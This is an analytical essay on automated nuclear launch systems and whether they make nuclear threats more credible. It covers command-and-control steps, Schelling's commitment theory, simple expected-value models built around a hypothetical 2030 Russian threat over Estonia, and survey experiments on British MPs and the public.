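# Automated nuclear launch systems: fear of accidents and the credibility of nuclear threats

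## What an automated launch system is and what a nuclear threat needs

An automated nuclear launch system is a computer system that, once somebody has switched it on, can launch nuclear weapons when set conditions hold, with no further human action. Most people know the idea from films such as *Dr. Strangelove*, but during the Cold War the Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", which left the last step to an officer in a bunker. Nuclear threats are hard to believe, and full automation might make them more credible, but it might also start a nuclear war by mistake.

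### From warning to launch

Going from a warning to a launch takes five steps: detection, assessment, decision, order and firing. The sensors, communications, people and procedures involved make up a state's nuclear command and control. In the United States, it consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

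Detection comes first. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines almost as soon as it lifts off, and ground stations pass the data to the command centres. Early-warning teams there give their commanders an assessment of how confident they are that an attack is under way. American practice requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, so that a fault in one is not mistaken for an attack. Radar detects an intercontinental missile later than the satellites do, about ten minutes after launch according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority.

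If the warning looks serious, officials bring the president into an emergency conference. The president alone decides, and can pick from a book of prepared strikes, ask for a new plan, or wait. To give the order, the president proves his identity with a code card, and the Pentagon's command centre turns his choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which can go out within a minute. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. The crews check the message against codes from a safe and turn their keys together, and two crews are enough to launch the missiles. The missiles can leave two minutes after the order arrives, and nobody can call them back.

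A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. He does not have to launch in that time. Submarines and bombers could survive a first strike and retaliate later, and Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American policy lets a president "ride out" an attack. But he would still be under pressure to decide quickly, based on a warning that could be wrong. Greg Weaver, a former senior planner for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Knight-Boyle that in early warning there is "almost no such thing as absolute certainty."

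A fictional crisis in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) helps show what automation would change. In 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a member of NATO. Vladimir Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Such an attack is the red line, the act that the threatening state says it will answer with force. In one version Putin keeps the final decision to launch, and in the other he has handed it to a computer.

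Suppose Russia's chain has the same five steps and Russia automates them one at a time. Detection hardly changes, because sensors already do most of it. Automating the assessment matters more, because software could label a radar track "strike aircraft" with no officer there to point out that the same base sends up a patrol every morning. Automating the decision changes the most. Putin now makes his choice days in advance, when he approves the condition, and he makes it about aircraft in general. He might prefer to let this particular one pass, but the system launches without his further approval.

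Automating the order removes people who can question it. General Robert Kehler, a former head of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, told Knight-Boyle that if a president woke him with an unexpected request for a strike, he would first want to know what was going on. Automating the work of the firing crews removes less protection against error than one might expect, because officers in an underground bunker have almost no information about why an order has come and so are poorly placed to catch a mistake. Most of the human protection against error comes from people in the middle of the chain of command.

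### Advice, delegation and a machine that fires

"Automation" covers arrangements with very different risks. The least risky is machine advice, in which software sorts sensor data or drafts options and a person decides. American policy currently goes no further than this. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the government's periodic statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision. General Anthony Cotton, while head of Strategic Command, said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions while keeping a human in the loop. Dumbacher, who worked on a 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans alone should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, expects AI to enter nuclear operations mainly through planning, intelligence and early warning.

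Keeping a human in the loop guarantees less than it seems to. In the Estonian case, Putin might still make the decision, but with only a screen reading "strike aircraft, high confidence" to go on. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) warns that decision-makers could end up trapped by such advice. Its main remedy is to keep early-warning systems separate from launch-authorisation systems, so that a person has to carry the result from one to the other.

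Delegation to a junior officer differs from automation and needs no computer, since a leader can authorise commanders in advance to fire. Perimeter combined delegation with automation. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, sensors looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, and the system checked whether its link to the leadership still worked. If the link was dead, the system passed launch authority to the officer in the bunker. Perimeter was semi-automated because a human still had to act. The officer could refuse, or could fire when the leadership would not have wanted it.

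Only a machine that fires by itself is an automated launch system in the full sense, though people still design it, switch it on and may keep a way to override it. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, distinguish a human "in the loop", whose positive action the system needs, from a human "on the loop", who only supervises. If nobody acts, a system with a person in the loop does not launch, while a system with a person on the loop does. If Putin had a system of the second kind aimed at Britain, the missile would launch if the officer able to override it were asleep, confused or cut off.

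How the system reaches a decision also matters. Older systems follow hard-coded rules, which are if-then instructions written by people. Airliner autopilots and nuclear power plants have used such systems for decades, and they are reliable in settings their designers foresaw but often do badly in others. For example, a rule to fire if more than ten fast aircraft cross a line will treat a mass evacuation flight as an attack if the rule's author never thought of one. Machine learning programs instead infer patterns from a large set of examples, and even their makers may be unable to tell which feature of the data a program is reacting to. An opponent can fool such a program with doctored inputs or corrupt the examples it learns from. There are also almost no real examples of nuclear war to learn from. The Arms Control Association describes a warning program that trains on thousands of simulated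 surprise attacks and then mistakes a conventional strike for the opening of a nuclear one.

Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario refers to Russia's "artificial intelligence systems" without specifying which kind they are. The two kinds would fail in different ways, so an expert's estimate of the danger should depend on which kind it is.

### Why nuclear threats are hard to believe

States use threats for deterrence, which aims to stop an opponent from doing something, and for compellence, which aims to make the opponent do something or undo what it has done. Compellence is generally harder because giving in is visible and humiliating, people tend to fight harder for what they already have, and a concession can leave the loser weaker in the next dispute. Some threats can be read either way. Putin's threat over Estonia is deterrent in that he wants to prevent air strikes, and compellent in that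 he wants NATO to abandon an alliance commitment. Schwartz and Horowitz concede that either reading is defensible.

A threat has to be credible, meaning that the target thinks the threatener is likely enough to carry it out. It also has to be effective, meaning that it makes the target unwilling to cross the red line. Let p be the target's estimate of the chance that crossing the red line brings the strike, C the harm the strike would do, and V what the target loses by giving way. If the target weighed only these, it would give way when p × C is greater than V. Credibility is p, but effectiveness depends on all three, so a fairly credible threat can still fail if the target cares enough about what is at stake. Because C is enormous for a nuclear strike, p does not need to be large for a nuclear threat to work.

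However, p may be close to zero. Two states are in a situation of mutually assured destruction when each knows that the other has a second-strike capability, the ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. If Russia fired at Britain, Britain or the United States could fire back, and Russia would have ruined itself for the sake of Estonia. British ministers can work this out, and they know that Putin can too. Even a threat against a country with no nuclear weapons is doubtful, since breaking a taboo that has held since 1945 would have severe political and economic consequences.

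### Does nuclear coercion work?

The best-known sceptics of nuclear coercion are Sechser and Fuhrmann. Their 2013 paper, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, examined more than 200 compellent threats backed by military force between 1918 and 2001 and found that those from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than the rest. Their 2017 book, *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*, added nineteen case studies and further statistics. According to the Cato Institute's summary, it found that nuclear states had no extra leverage in territorial disputes and were as likely as others to make concessions in high-stakes confrontations. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are often redundant for coercion, that the consequences of using them would be too severe, and that what the threatener stands to gain is seldom worth it. In the book's closing chapter, *Nuclear Coercion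 in Myth and Reality*, they conclude that nuclear threats for offensive purposes "fundamentally lack credibility," though they accept that the weapons are useful for self-defence.

Their favourite kind of example closely resembles the Estonia case. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, near Kargil, hoping that its nuclear arsenal would make India accept the new situation. India fought back, and the attempt failed.

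Believers in nuclear coercion answer with brinkmanship, the practice of winning concessions by raising a shared risk of nuclear war. The economist Thomas Schelling described it as a "threat that leaves something to chance". On this view, Putin needs to create a situation that might escape everyone's control, then leave NATO to decide how much risk of nuclear war to accept for Estonia. He does not need to persuade anybody that he would calmly choose to destroy Russia. Some evidence suggests that governments take such risks seriously. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a press report that American intelligence agencies at one point put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. That estimate concerned a desperate army, though, and does not show that Russian threats won any concessions.

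Colleagues who largely agree with the sceptics have also criticised their statistics. In *Roundtable XI-15* (Trager, Beardsley and colleagues, 2020), a set of reviews of the 2017 book, Kyle Beardsley objected that states do not acquire nuclear weapons at random. If the states that build them are ambitious, or had been struggling to get their way, an average success rate may hide a real benefit. He also noted that a better-armed state will probably ask for more, so its failures may be failures to win larger concessions. Dan Reiter pointed out that there have been only nineteen overt nuclear threats, and that brinkmanship did seem to influence events in two important cases. He compared nuclear coercion to a fire axe behind glass, useful only in rare and dire circumstances.

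Reiter's position seems the most defensible. The historical record is strong evidence that a nuclear arsenal does not routinely get a state what it wants, but much weaker evidence that no nuclear threat could ever work. It provides no evidence about automated threats, because it includes no case of a state using an automated launch system to coerce another. The sceptics' case relies heavily on people's reluctance to give a suicidal order, which automation is meant to remove.

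### Whose fear, and of what

Accidental use means nuclear use by mistake, when nobody has crossed the red line. Its actual risk depends on the sensors, software and procedures. The perceived risk is what somebody believes the risk to be, and the two can differ completely. If Putin only pretends to have switched his system on, the machine adds no actual risk, but the perceived risk may be high. If he switches it on in secret, NATO faces the danger without knowing it, and his threat is no stronger.

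People can also trust a machine they know about too little or too much. Horowitz and colleagues review experiments in which people reject an algorithm they have watched outperform humans, and others in which people defer to an automated system despite contrary evidence in front of them. A survey that finds widespread fear of accidents therefore measures perceived risk, which is what matters for whether a threat works, but it is weak evidence of how often the system would fire in error.

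Horowitz and colleagues distinguish accidental escalation, which a malfunction or human error might cause, from inadvertent escalation, in which a state deliberately does something without realising that it crosses the other side's line. If Russia's software counted a NATO reconnaissance flight as a strike aircraft, the escalation could be either kind. It would be accidental if the software misread the aircraft and inadvertent if the software applied a rule that NATO had misunderstood, but the result for Britain would be the same.

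It also matters which country's public a survey questions. In the Estonian scenario, the British are the target, so they have to judge how likely a missile launch is and whether to back down. Russians would have to decide whether they want their own state to run such a system. Fear of a misfire may therefore lead Britons to want NATO to hold back and Russians to want the machine switched off. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a belief in accidents may lower public support for adopting automated launch systems, but they questioned British people, so this is a conjecture about how the public in an adopting country would respond.

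Governments may not share their publics' fears. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states most willing to accept the risks of automation to be those that doubt their second-strike capability. Such a state may fear that a machine will fire by mistake, but it also fears that it could not fire back without one.

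## Theory: how giving up control could help or harm a threat

An automated launch system could strengthen Putin's threat over Estonia in two ways. It could stop him from changing his mind once NATO had crossed the red line, which strategists call tying hands. It could also expose both sides to a war that nobody ordered, and NATO might give way to avoid that danger. Schwartz and Horowitz draw on both ideas, which are easy to confuse because both involve a leader giving up some control, but they require different systems. A system meant to tie Putin's hands should fire whenever NATO crosses the line and at no other time, while one meant to frighten NATO with the risk of accidental war has to be capable of launching by mistake.

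### Tying hands

Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so the victim has a reason to doubt it. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968) described this problem in threats generally, and nuclear threats are an extreme case. Schelling's remedy was for the threatener to remove his own way out. As he put it in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself."

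The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver throws his steering wheel out of the window in plain view, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. A review in The New York Review of Books of a book by Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, compared his account of escalation between nuclear powers to this game.

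Armies have long done something similar by burning the bridge behind them. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, gives the example of the Greek commander Xenophon, who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine so that the enemy could see they would have to fight. Schelling also borrows the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance". Before a collision, there is often a period when only one party can still prevent it, and the law holds that party responsible. When both sides dread the collision, the advantage often goes to the one who leaves the last chance to the other. If Putin keeps the final decision, NATO can send its aircraft and leave him with the awful choice of whether to launch, but if a computer decides, the last human choice before a launch is NATO's.

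Kahn took the idea to its limit by imagining a "doomsday machine" that would automatically destroy human life if the Soviet Union crossed a stated line. He meant it as a warning, since nobody could control such a deterrent. In Stanley Kubrick's film Dr. Strangelove, the title character praises a similar machine because it rules out "human meddling". Dan Reiter, quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, makes the point without satire: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

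Fear of suicide cannot deter Reiter's computer, but it presumably can deter Putin, who has to switch the computer on. Switching it on is less mad than firing would be, because he can hope that NATO will stay behind the line and the computer will never fire. Schelling thought that a government would not be crazy to bind itself in this way if it could be sure that its opponent understood what would follow and could control its own actions. He also thought it would be hard to make anyone believe that the government had bound itself, because the Soviets would always expect the Americans to think again and find a way to give them what his children called "one more chance".

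Some leaders have tried to get the benefit of giving up control through statements alone. In 1959 Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, "our rockets will fly automatically." By Harriman's account, Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated "automatically" in chorus. Three years later, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis, John Kennedy announced that any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the western hemisphere would bring a "full retaliatory response" upon the Soviet Union. Schelling thought Kennedy's statement was not entirely incredible, and that merely making it must have raised the odds that a single explosion would start a full nuclear war. But he doubted that a government that has to look responsible could keep looking impetuous forever.

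### The threat that leaves something to chance

Schelling's better-known idea works even if leaders can still turn back. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes a threat of the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure." The uncertainty has to come from something outside the threatener's control, such as a false alarm, a mechanical failure, an officer's panic or a misreading of the other side's intentions. Schelling expected such dangers to grow when forces go on alert in a crisis and to shrink when the crisis passes. An aggressor who starts a crisis therefore raises the chance of war, even if everyone is certain that no leader would choose one.

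Schelling describes the brink of war as a curved slope that gets steeper and more slippery, rather than a cliff edge where a person can stand firmly and decide whether to jump. Neither the climbers nor the onlookers know exactly how far down it is safe to go. Two adversaries roped together on such a slope have reason to fear each other's steps, even if both are sane.

A government also cannot create the danger just by announcing it. Schelling says it cannot tell its enemy that it was about 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do something that makes the situation harder to control. He compares this to two people in a rowing boat. The threat "Row, or I'll tip us both over" is hard to believe, but a passenger who starts rocking the boat is persuasive, because the boat may tip whether he wants it to or not.

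A target also learns more by defying an automatic threat than by defying one that only creates a risk of war. If NATO sends its aircraft and a machine that was supposed to fire does nothing, NATO learns that the machine was faulty or switched off, and has little reason to believe the next such threat. But if there was only a risk of war, and no war follows, NATO learns almost nothing. Schelling compares this to surviving one turn of Russian roulette, which doesn't show that the next turn is safe.

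The political scientist Robert Powell later built formal models of these contests. In them, each state can quit or raise the shared risk further, and neither knows how much risk the other will bear. The more determined state can lose, because it may overestimate its opponent's determination and quit first.

Bad sensors or badly written rules in an automated system could create the kind of chance Schelling described. But his argument did not depend on automation, because he thought ordinary governments were unpredictable enough. A decision in a crisis may depend on who is in the room, which studies happen to be finished and what a subordinate does with delegated authority. So some of the danger an automated system would bring to a crisis already exists, and automation might even remove a little of it, since software cannot panic.

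### When the risk of accident cancels the threat

The earlier rule was that a target gives way when p × C, the chance of a strike times its harm, is greater than the stake, V. That rule assumes that giving way makes the target safe, which may not be true if an automated launch system is running.

Let q be the target's estimate of the chance of accidental use if it respects the red line, and let p now cover every way in which crossing the line could end in nuclear use, accidents included. Crossing has an expected cost of p × C. Giving way has an expected cost of V + q × C. The target therefore gives way when

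(p − q) × C > V.

All the numbers below are invented. Suppose the stake is 1 and the loss from nuclear use is 10. The loss from a real nuclear strike would be far larger, but 10 keeps the arithmetic simple. The target then gives way only if p exceeds q by more than 0.1.

| Who or what decides | p | q | (p − q) × C | What the target does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putin | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.8 | Crosses the line |
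| A fairly reliable machine | 0.25 | 0.05 | 2.0 | Gives way |
| An error-prone machine | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.8 | Crosses the line |

NATO is in much more danger facing the error-prone machine than it was when Putin decided, but it is just as willing to send its aircraft. The threat's credibility rose by 13 points, but the risk of an accident rose by the same amount and cancelled the gain. A British minister might see little point in abandoning Estonia if the machine may launch anyway. This is plausible because automation raised the public's estimates of both chances by similar amounts in Schwartz and Horowitz's first British survey.

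The risk of accidents can also strengthen the threat. Suppose NATO is sure that Putin would never deliberately fire. It might still put p at 0.12, because having many strike aircraft in the air gives sensors and nervous crews more chances to make a mistake. If the risk without those aircraft is 0.04, the additional 0.08 helps deter NATO. This is Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance" in the model's terms. Its strength depends on how much of the danger NATO can avoid by doing what Putin wants.

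Schelling himself worked on accidental fulfilment of threats and left this effect out. One of his examples is a watchdog whose tendency to bite innocent passers-by is proportionate to its tendency to bite trespassers. In his formula the dog's mistakes are a cost to its owner, but they make no difference to how fierce the dog must be to keep trespassers out, because he calculates the trespasser's choice as if staying out were perfectly safe. Suppose instead that the target knows that q is a fixed share, a, of p. It then gives way only when

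p > (V ÷ C) ÷ (1 − a).

With the same stake and cost as before, a dog that never bites the wrong person needs to pose a danger of just over 10 percent. A dog that bites passers-by a fifth as often as trespassers needs to pose a danger of 12.5 percent. For the error-prone machine, where a is 68 percent, p would have to exceed 31 percent, but it is only 25 percent.

The weakest part of this model is the value of C. If nuclear use is a thousand times worse for the target than losing the stake, a gap of a tenth of a percentage point between p and q is enough to make the target give way. Putin's threat would then succeed easily even without a machine, and nuclear blackmail would nearly always work, which is not what Sechser and Fuhrmann found in the historical record. Targets may think the gap is almost zero, or they may count far more in the stake than the territory in dispute, such as the survival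 of an alliance and the demands that might come next. They may also not decide by comparing expected losses. The model is better at showing whether a change makes a target more or less likely to give way than at predicting what a government will do.

### When the danger lasts until somebody yields

The accident risk in the table continues whatever NATO does. A threatener could instead create a risk that ends when the target complies. Schelling's ideal device for this was a little black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, and with a known probability the box sets off total war. The owner shows the Russians that the box will keep running until they meet his demands and that he cannot stop it, so he never has to claim that he would choose war.

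Suppose the box has a 1 percent chance of going off each day. The chance that it goes off at least once in 30 days is then 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26 percent. If nuclear use would be ten times as bad for the target as losing the stake, a target that plans to hold out for 30 days faces an expected loss of 2.6 times the stake. The expected loss exceeds the stake on the eleventh day. In this example, the risk of an accident adds to the pressure on the target even if it thinks a deliberate strike is impossible.

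The target might still hold out, because the threatener is in the same danger and could lose his nerve. With these numbers, waiting one more day makes sense only if the target thinks there is more than a one-in-eleven chance that the threatener will switch the box off that day. If the threatener cannot switch it off, the target gains nothing by waiting. This is why Schelling remarked that the tactic may be less risky the more automatic the mechanism is, since the enemy has less reason to prolong the danger by testing the threatener's intentions.

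The box's daily chance of going off also has to be fairly low, because the danger begins before the target has had time to comply. Schelling imagines a driver who presses the accelerator to the floor to make an armed hitchhiker throw his gun out of the window. The driver has to survive the speed while the hitchhiker makes up his mind. If NATO needed three days to meet a demand, a box set at 1 percent a day would have about a 3 percent chance of going off in that time. At 20 percent a day, the chance would be about 49 percent, and if the box did go off, it would probably destroy both sides over a demand that NATO had already accepted.

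Putin's system in the Estonian scenario is a poor match for the box. He wants to keep NATO's aircraft away for as long as Russian troops are in Estonia, so if NATO holds back, he has no obvious reason to switch the system off. NATO would give up Estonia and still face the risk of an accident, perhaps for years. That risk would help Putin if NATO expected him to shut the system down after the crisis, or if he offered to do so in return for something specific, such as recognition of the annexation, and NATO believed him.

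Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a greater perceived risk of accident could make the target more likely to back down, out of "a logical desire to avoid a devastating accident" or out of psychological risk aversion. The logical desire is a reason to back down only if doing so reduces the risk, whereas risk aversion may lead frightened people to prefer any course that looks less like fighting, even if the risk stays the same. If a study finds that fear of accidents and willingness to yield rise together, interpreting that result requires knowing what people thought would happen to the automated system after the target backed down.

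### What the threatener pays

An automated launch system also endangers Russia. Suppose automation raises the chance of a NATO concession by nine percentage points, and nuclear war would do Russia ten times as much harm as the stake is worth. The higher chance of a concession is worth 0.09 of the stake, so automation leaves Russia worse off if it raises the risk of nuclear war by more than 0.9 percentage points. If the harm is a thousand times the stake, which is closer to the truth for a country facing British and American retaliation, the limit falls to 0.009 percentage points, or about one in 11,000. Spread over a 30-day crisis, that is about three in a million per day. It is hard to see how anyone could show in advance that a launch system met this standard, because nobody can test one in a real nuclear crisis.

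Malfunctions are only part of the added risk, because even a machine that works perfectly will fire if NATO crosses the line despite the threat. Suppose automation raises NATO's chance of giving way from 50 to 59 percent, and the system is the fairly reliable one in the table. If the table's estimates are accurate, the total chance of nuclear use with Putin in control is half of 12 percent plus half of 4 percent, or 8 percent. With the machine, it is 41 percent of 25 percent plus 59 percent of 5 percent, or about 13 percent. That increase of roughly five points is more than five times the largest increase Russia could accept without being worse off, even if nuclear war were only ten times as bad for it as losing the stake.

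Schelling's way around this was to make the threat smaller. He observed that a threat bigger than it needs to be does no harm if it succeeds, so the harm comes only from failure. A threat can fail for reasons unrelated to its size: the threatener may have misjudged what the target wants, the message may not have got through, or the target may already have committed itself to the forbidden act. If the chance of such a failure is 20 percent, success is worth 1 to the threatener, and nuclear use is worth −10, then a threat to strike for certain has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2. A threat to strike with a probability of 10 percent has an expected value of 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.6. In the earlier example, a probability just above 10 percent was enough to make a target give way if it felt safe on its own side of the line.

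This result is a problem for the case for automated threats, because the appeal of automation is supposed to be certainty. On Schelling's reasoning, a machine that always fires is a far larger threat than the threatener needs. But his argument depends on a special assumption, as he points out. He compares targets to burglars, some of whom steal for money and will respond to a modest chance of prison, while others steal for fun and will not respond to any threat. If burglars instead vary gradually in how easily they are deterred, a higher chance of punishment deters a few more of them, and the threatener has to weigh those extra successes against the greater harm when a threat fails.

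### Making the machine believed

An adversary can't see launch software the way one driver can see that another has thrown away the steering wheel. An essay on *Dr. Strangelove* in The India Forum (2025) cites the film's objection that a doomsday machine has no deterrent value if its owner keeps it secret. The same objection makes Perimeter puzzling, since the Soviet Union did not advertise it.

A state can easily announce an automated launch system, but proving that the system exists is much harder. Schelling described the general problem in 1960, noting that a government that demonstrates a new weapon to make a threat persuasive may help its enemy prepare a defence. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, apply this point to launch software. A state is very unlikely to share its source code, because the enemy might find a weakness in it. Even sharing the code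 would prove little, because outsiders could not check that the launch system was running the code they had read.

If automation helps a state coerce others, a state may be tempted to bluff, claiming to have automated in order to win concessions without the danger. Its opponents know this and should discount the claim. Schwartz and Horowitz think several things might make it believable anyway. Recent progress in AI makes automation technically plausible. A leader who is losing a war might be desperate enough to automate, and an autocrat who distrusts his generals might prefer a computer to an officer. Public claims put a leader's reputation at risk, and spies or intercepted messages may show whether he is lying. In their academic article, they add that he could stage a test of the system or make the claim privately to the target government.

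Intelligence is probably the strongest of these checks, but a bluffing state will also try to deceive the other side's spies. Reputation works slowly because a lie does no damage until someone exposes it, and the most direct way to expose it is to cross the red line and see what happens. A suspicious autocrat who trusts no general with launch authority may not trust his programmers either.

Schwartz and Horowitz also argue that the target does not need to be certain. In the model, whether this is right depends on the stake and on how reliable NATO thinks the machine is. Suppose NATO does not know whether it faces Putin alone or the fairly reliable machine. With the stake at 1 and the cost of nuclear use at 10, it gives way if it thinks the chance that the machine is on is above one in six. The threshold is this low because NATO was already close to giving way. If the stake were 2, even certainty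 that the machine was on would only make NATO indifferent between giving way and standing firm. If NATO thinks the machine is the error-prone one, believing that it is on makes no difference, because the gap between p and q is the same with or without it.

The target also has to believe that nobody will override the machine. Any sensible government would want some way to stop a launch on a false alarm. However, an override quick enough to stop a mistaken launch is also quick enough to stop a launch that NATO has provoked, and NATO may expect Putin to use it. Removing the override makes the threat more credible but also makes accidents more likely. The removal is also hard to demonstrate, since a state would have to prove that no hidden switch exists.

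### If both sides automate

Giving up control, like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, works only if the other side can still back down. Suppose NATO responded to Putin's announcement with its own system, which would automatically strike Russian forces in Estonia if they crossed a certain river. If a Russian commander crossed it by mistake, NATO's computer would launch missiles, and Russia's computer would detect them and fire a nuclear weapon at Britain, without either leader having made a decision. Schelling worried about human versions of this, in which one side commits itself but the news doesn't reach the other in time, and both may end up committed to incompatible positions. People who discover this can sometimes back down, despite the embarrassment, but two automated systems would launch once their conditions were met unless somebody interrupted them.

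Automation on both sides would not always be disastrous. If each state's red line was a nuclear attack on its own territory, both could respect the other's line indefinitely, and accidents would be the main danger. The Estonia case is different because the lines conflict. Russia's line is crossed if NATO defends a member state, and NATO's would be crossed if Russia attacked one.

If both sides might automate, each also has a reason to do so first. The first state to automate, if believed, leaves its opponent with the last clear chance to avoid disaster. The second state gains much less from automating, because the first has already bound itself, and the second system adds to the danger for both. If two independent systems each had a 1 percent chance of launching on any day, the chance of at least one launch in 30 days would be about 45 percent, against 26 percent for one system.

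Even that assumes that the systems do not affect each other. Schelling describes an armed householder who goes downstairs and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. If Russia's and NATO's software each treated the other side's preparations as the start of an attack, a false alarm on one side could prompt preparations that set off an alarm on the other.

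### Other ways of tying hands

Putin could bind himself without a computer, for example by delegating launch authority to commanders in the field. Schelling mentions American proposals of this kind, including some from the 1964 presidential campaign, that were partly meant to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to seem to the enemy to do so. In the model, an officer who is readier to fire than a president raises p, his mistakes raise q, and his freedom to refuse lowers both.

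Putting forces on high alert comes closest to Schelling's black box. It makes an accident more likely during the crisis, and other states can observe at least some of the preparations. The threatener can also stand the forces down when the target complies, so the target can end the danger, which may not be possible with a launch system that stays on. Schwartz and Horowitz object that with all these methods, a person still has to decide to launch unless something malfunctions.

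The political scientist James Fearon argued that a leader who abandons a public threat loses support at home, a penalty known as an audience cost, and that the prospect of this penalty makes the threat more believable. Scott Sagan, a scholar of nuclear weapons, feared that the same pressure could push leaders to carry out their threats. American presidents have hinted that they might answer a chemical or biological attack with a nuclear strike, and he thought such hints could trap a president into using nuclear weapons to protect his reputation.

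Researchers tested Sagan's fear in a survey experiment on 1,001 American adults. Participants read about a fictional President Smith, who had intelligence that North Korea was about to launch a chemical attack. Some read that he only announced this. Others read that he warned of a devastating response with "all military options" on the table, and others that he explicitly threatened to use the American nuclear arsenal. In the scenario, North Korea then attacked the Japanese island of Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 American troops. Smith responded with either a nuclear or a non-nuclear strike, and participants said how much they approved of his handling of the crisis.

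When Smith made the vague threat and then used only conventional weapons, participants approved of him about as much as if he had made no threat. When he explicitly threatened nuclear use and did not follow through, they approved of him significantly less. After the vague threat, a nuclear strike lowered his approval more than a conventional one did. Neither threat made participants more supportive of using nuclear weapons. In a smaller follow-up, people thought nuclear use was almost as likely after the vague threat as after the explicit one, so they seem to have understood the hint and chosen not to penalize him for not carrying it out.

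Explicit nuclear threats therefore constrain a president a little, and vague ones hardly at all. Smith only partly backed down, since he still struck North Korea, and a president who did nothing might suffer more. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that finds audience costs in autocracies "to some extent", but their participants were Americans judging an American president, so the answers are weak evidence of how Russians would react if Putin backed down.

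The same trade-off applies to claims about automation. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a state might be deliberately vague about whether it had switched on an automated system, to limit the damage to its reputation and the risk of escalation. If Putin were vague, he could back out with little embarrassment, but NATO would know that and have less reason to believe him. If he announced the system and then let NATO aircraft fly over Estonia unharmed, he would look foolish. He would probably prefer that to a nuclear war, so the announcement alone would not commit him very firmly.

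## Survey experiments on British legislators and the British public

No government has ever faced an automated nuclear threat, so the nearest thing to direct evidence comes from people asked to imagine one. Schwartz and Horowitz presented the Estonian crisis to two samples of the British public and a group of Members of Parliament (MPs), varying how Putin would carry out his threat. They randomized which version each member of the public read and which version each MP read first. Any consistent gap between the answers should therefore come from the threat rather than from differences between respondents.

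The researchers registered their predictions before collecting data. They expected automation to make Britons think nuclear use more likely if NATO crossed the red line, and to make them more willing to back down. They also expected more fear of accidental use, because the technology is unfamiliar, faulty flight-control software had recently caused fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliners, chatbots make obvious mistakes, and films have portrayed computers in control of missiles as dangerous. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, could have reduced that fear, but they expected its effect to be smaller.

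The other predictions were about how the threat might hurt Putin. If automation made Britons feel more threatened by Russia, they might want a bigger military budget and be less willing to give up their own nuclear weapons. Putin would then face a better-armed opponent, but only some years after any benefit he got from the threat during the crisis.

### What the participants read

Participants read a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine had ended in 2025, with Russia holding large parts of the east but not Kyiv, and Putin was still in power with a large nuclear stockpile. Someone who reads only that Putin has given a computer control of his nuclear arsenal might guess that he is losing a war or has fallen out with his generals, and respond to that guess. Giving everyone the same background makes such guesses less likely.

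In the first version of the scenario, Putin gave a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. He told NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, and added that Russian radar and satellites could detect either. After answering questions about this version, participants read another in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign of such an attack.

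In the 2023 survey, about half the participants then read that Putin would make the final decision himself, and that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed his order to the Russian military. The other half read that Putin had publicly announced a fully automated response, in which Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch a nuclear weapon if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft, and a computer would make the final decision. They also read that the intelligence agencies had confirmed this order and that the system was on.

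Some of this wording probably made the contrast between the human and automated threats sharper than necessary. Saying that Putin would make the final decision implies that he might still decide against launching, so the human version looks weaker than it would without that sentence. The automated version also included another public announcement, which puts more of Putin's reputation at stake whether or not a computer is involved.

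The computer's trigger was also broader than Putin's red line. He threatened to respond to an attack on his forces in Estonia, but participants were not told that the computer would react only to missiles or aircraft aimed at those forces. A careful reader might conclude that a squadron moving to a base in Poland could set it off. A nuclear launch in that case would count as accidental use, because NATO would not have attacked anybody. Some of the fear of accidents that participants expressed could therefore be a reasonable response to a badly defined trigger rather than distrust of computers as such.

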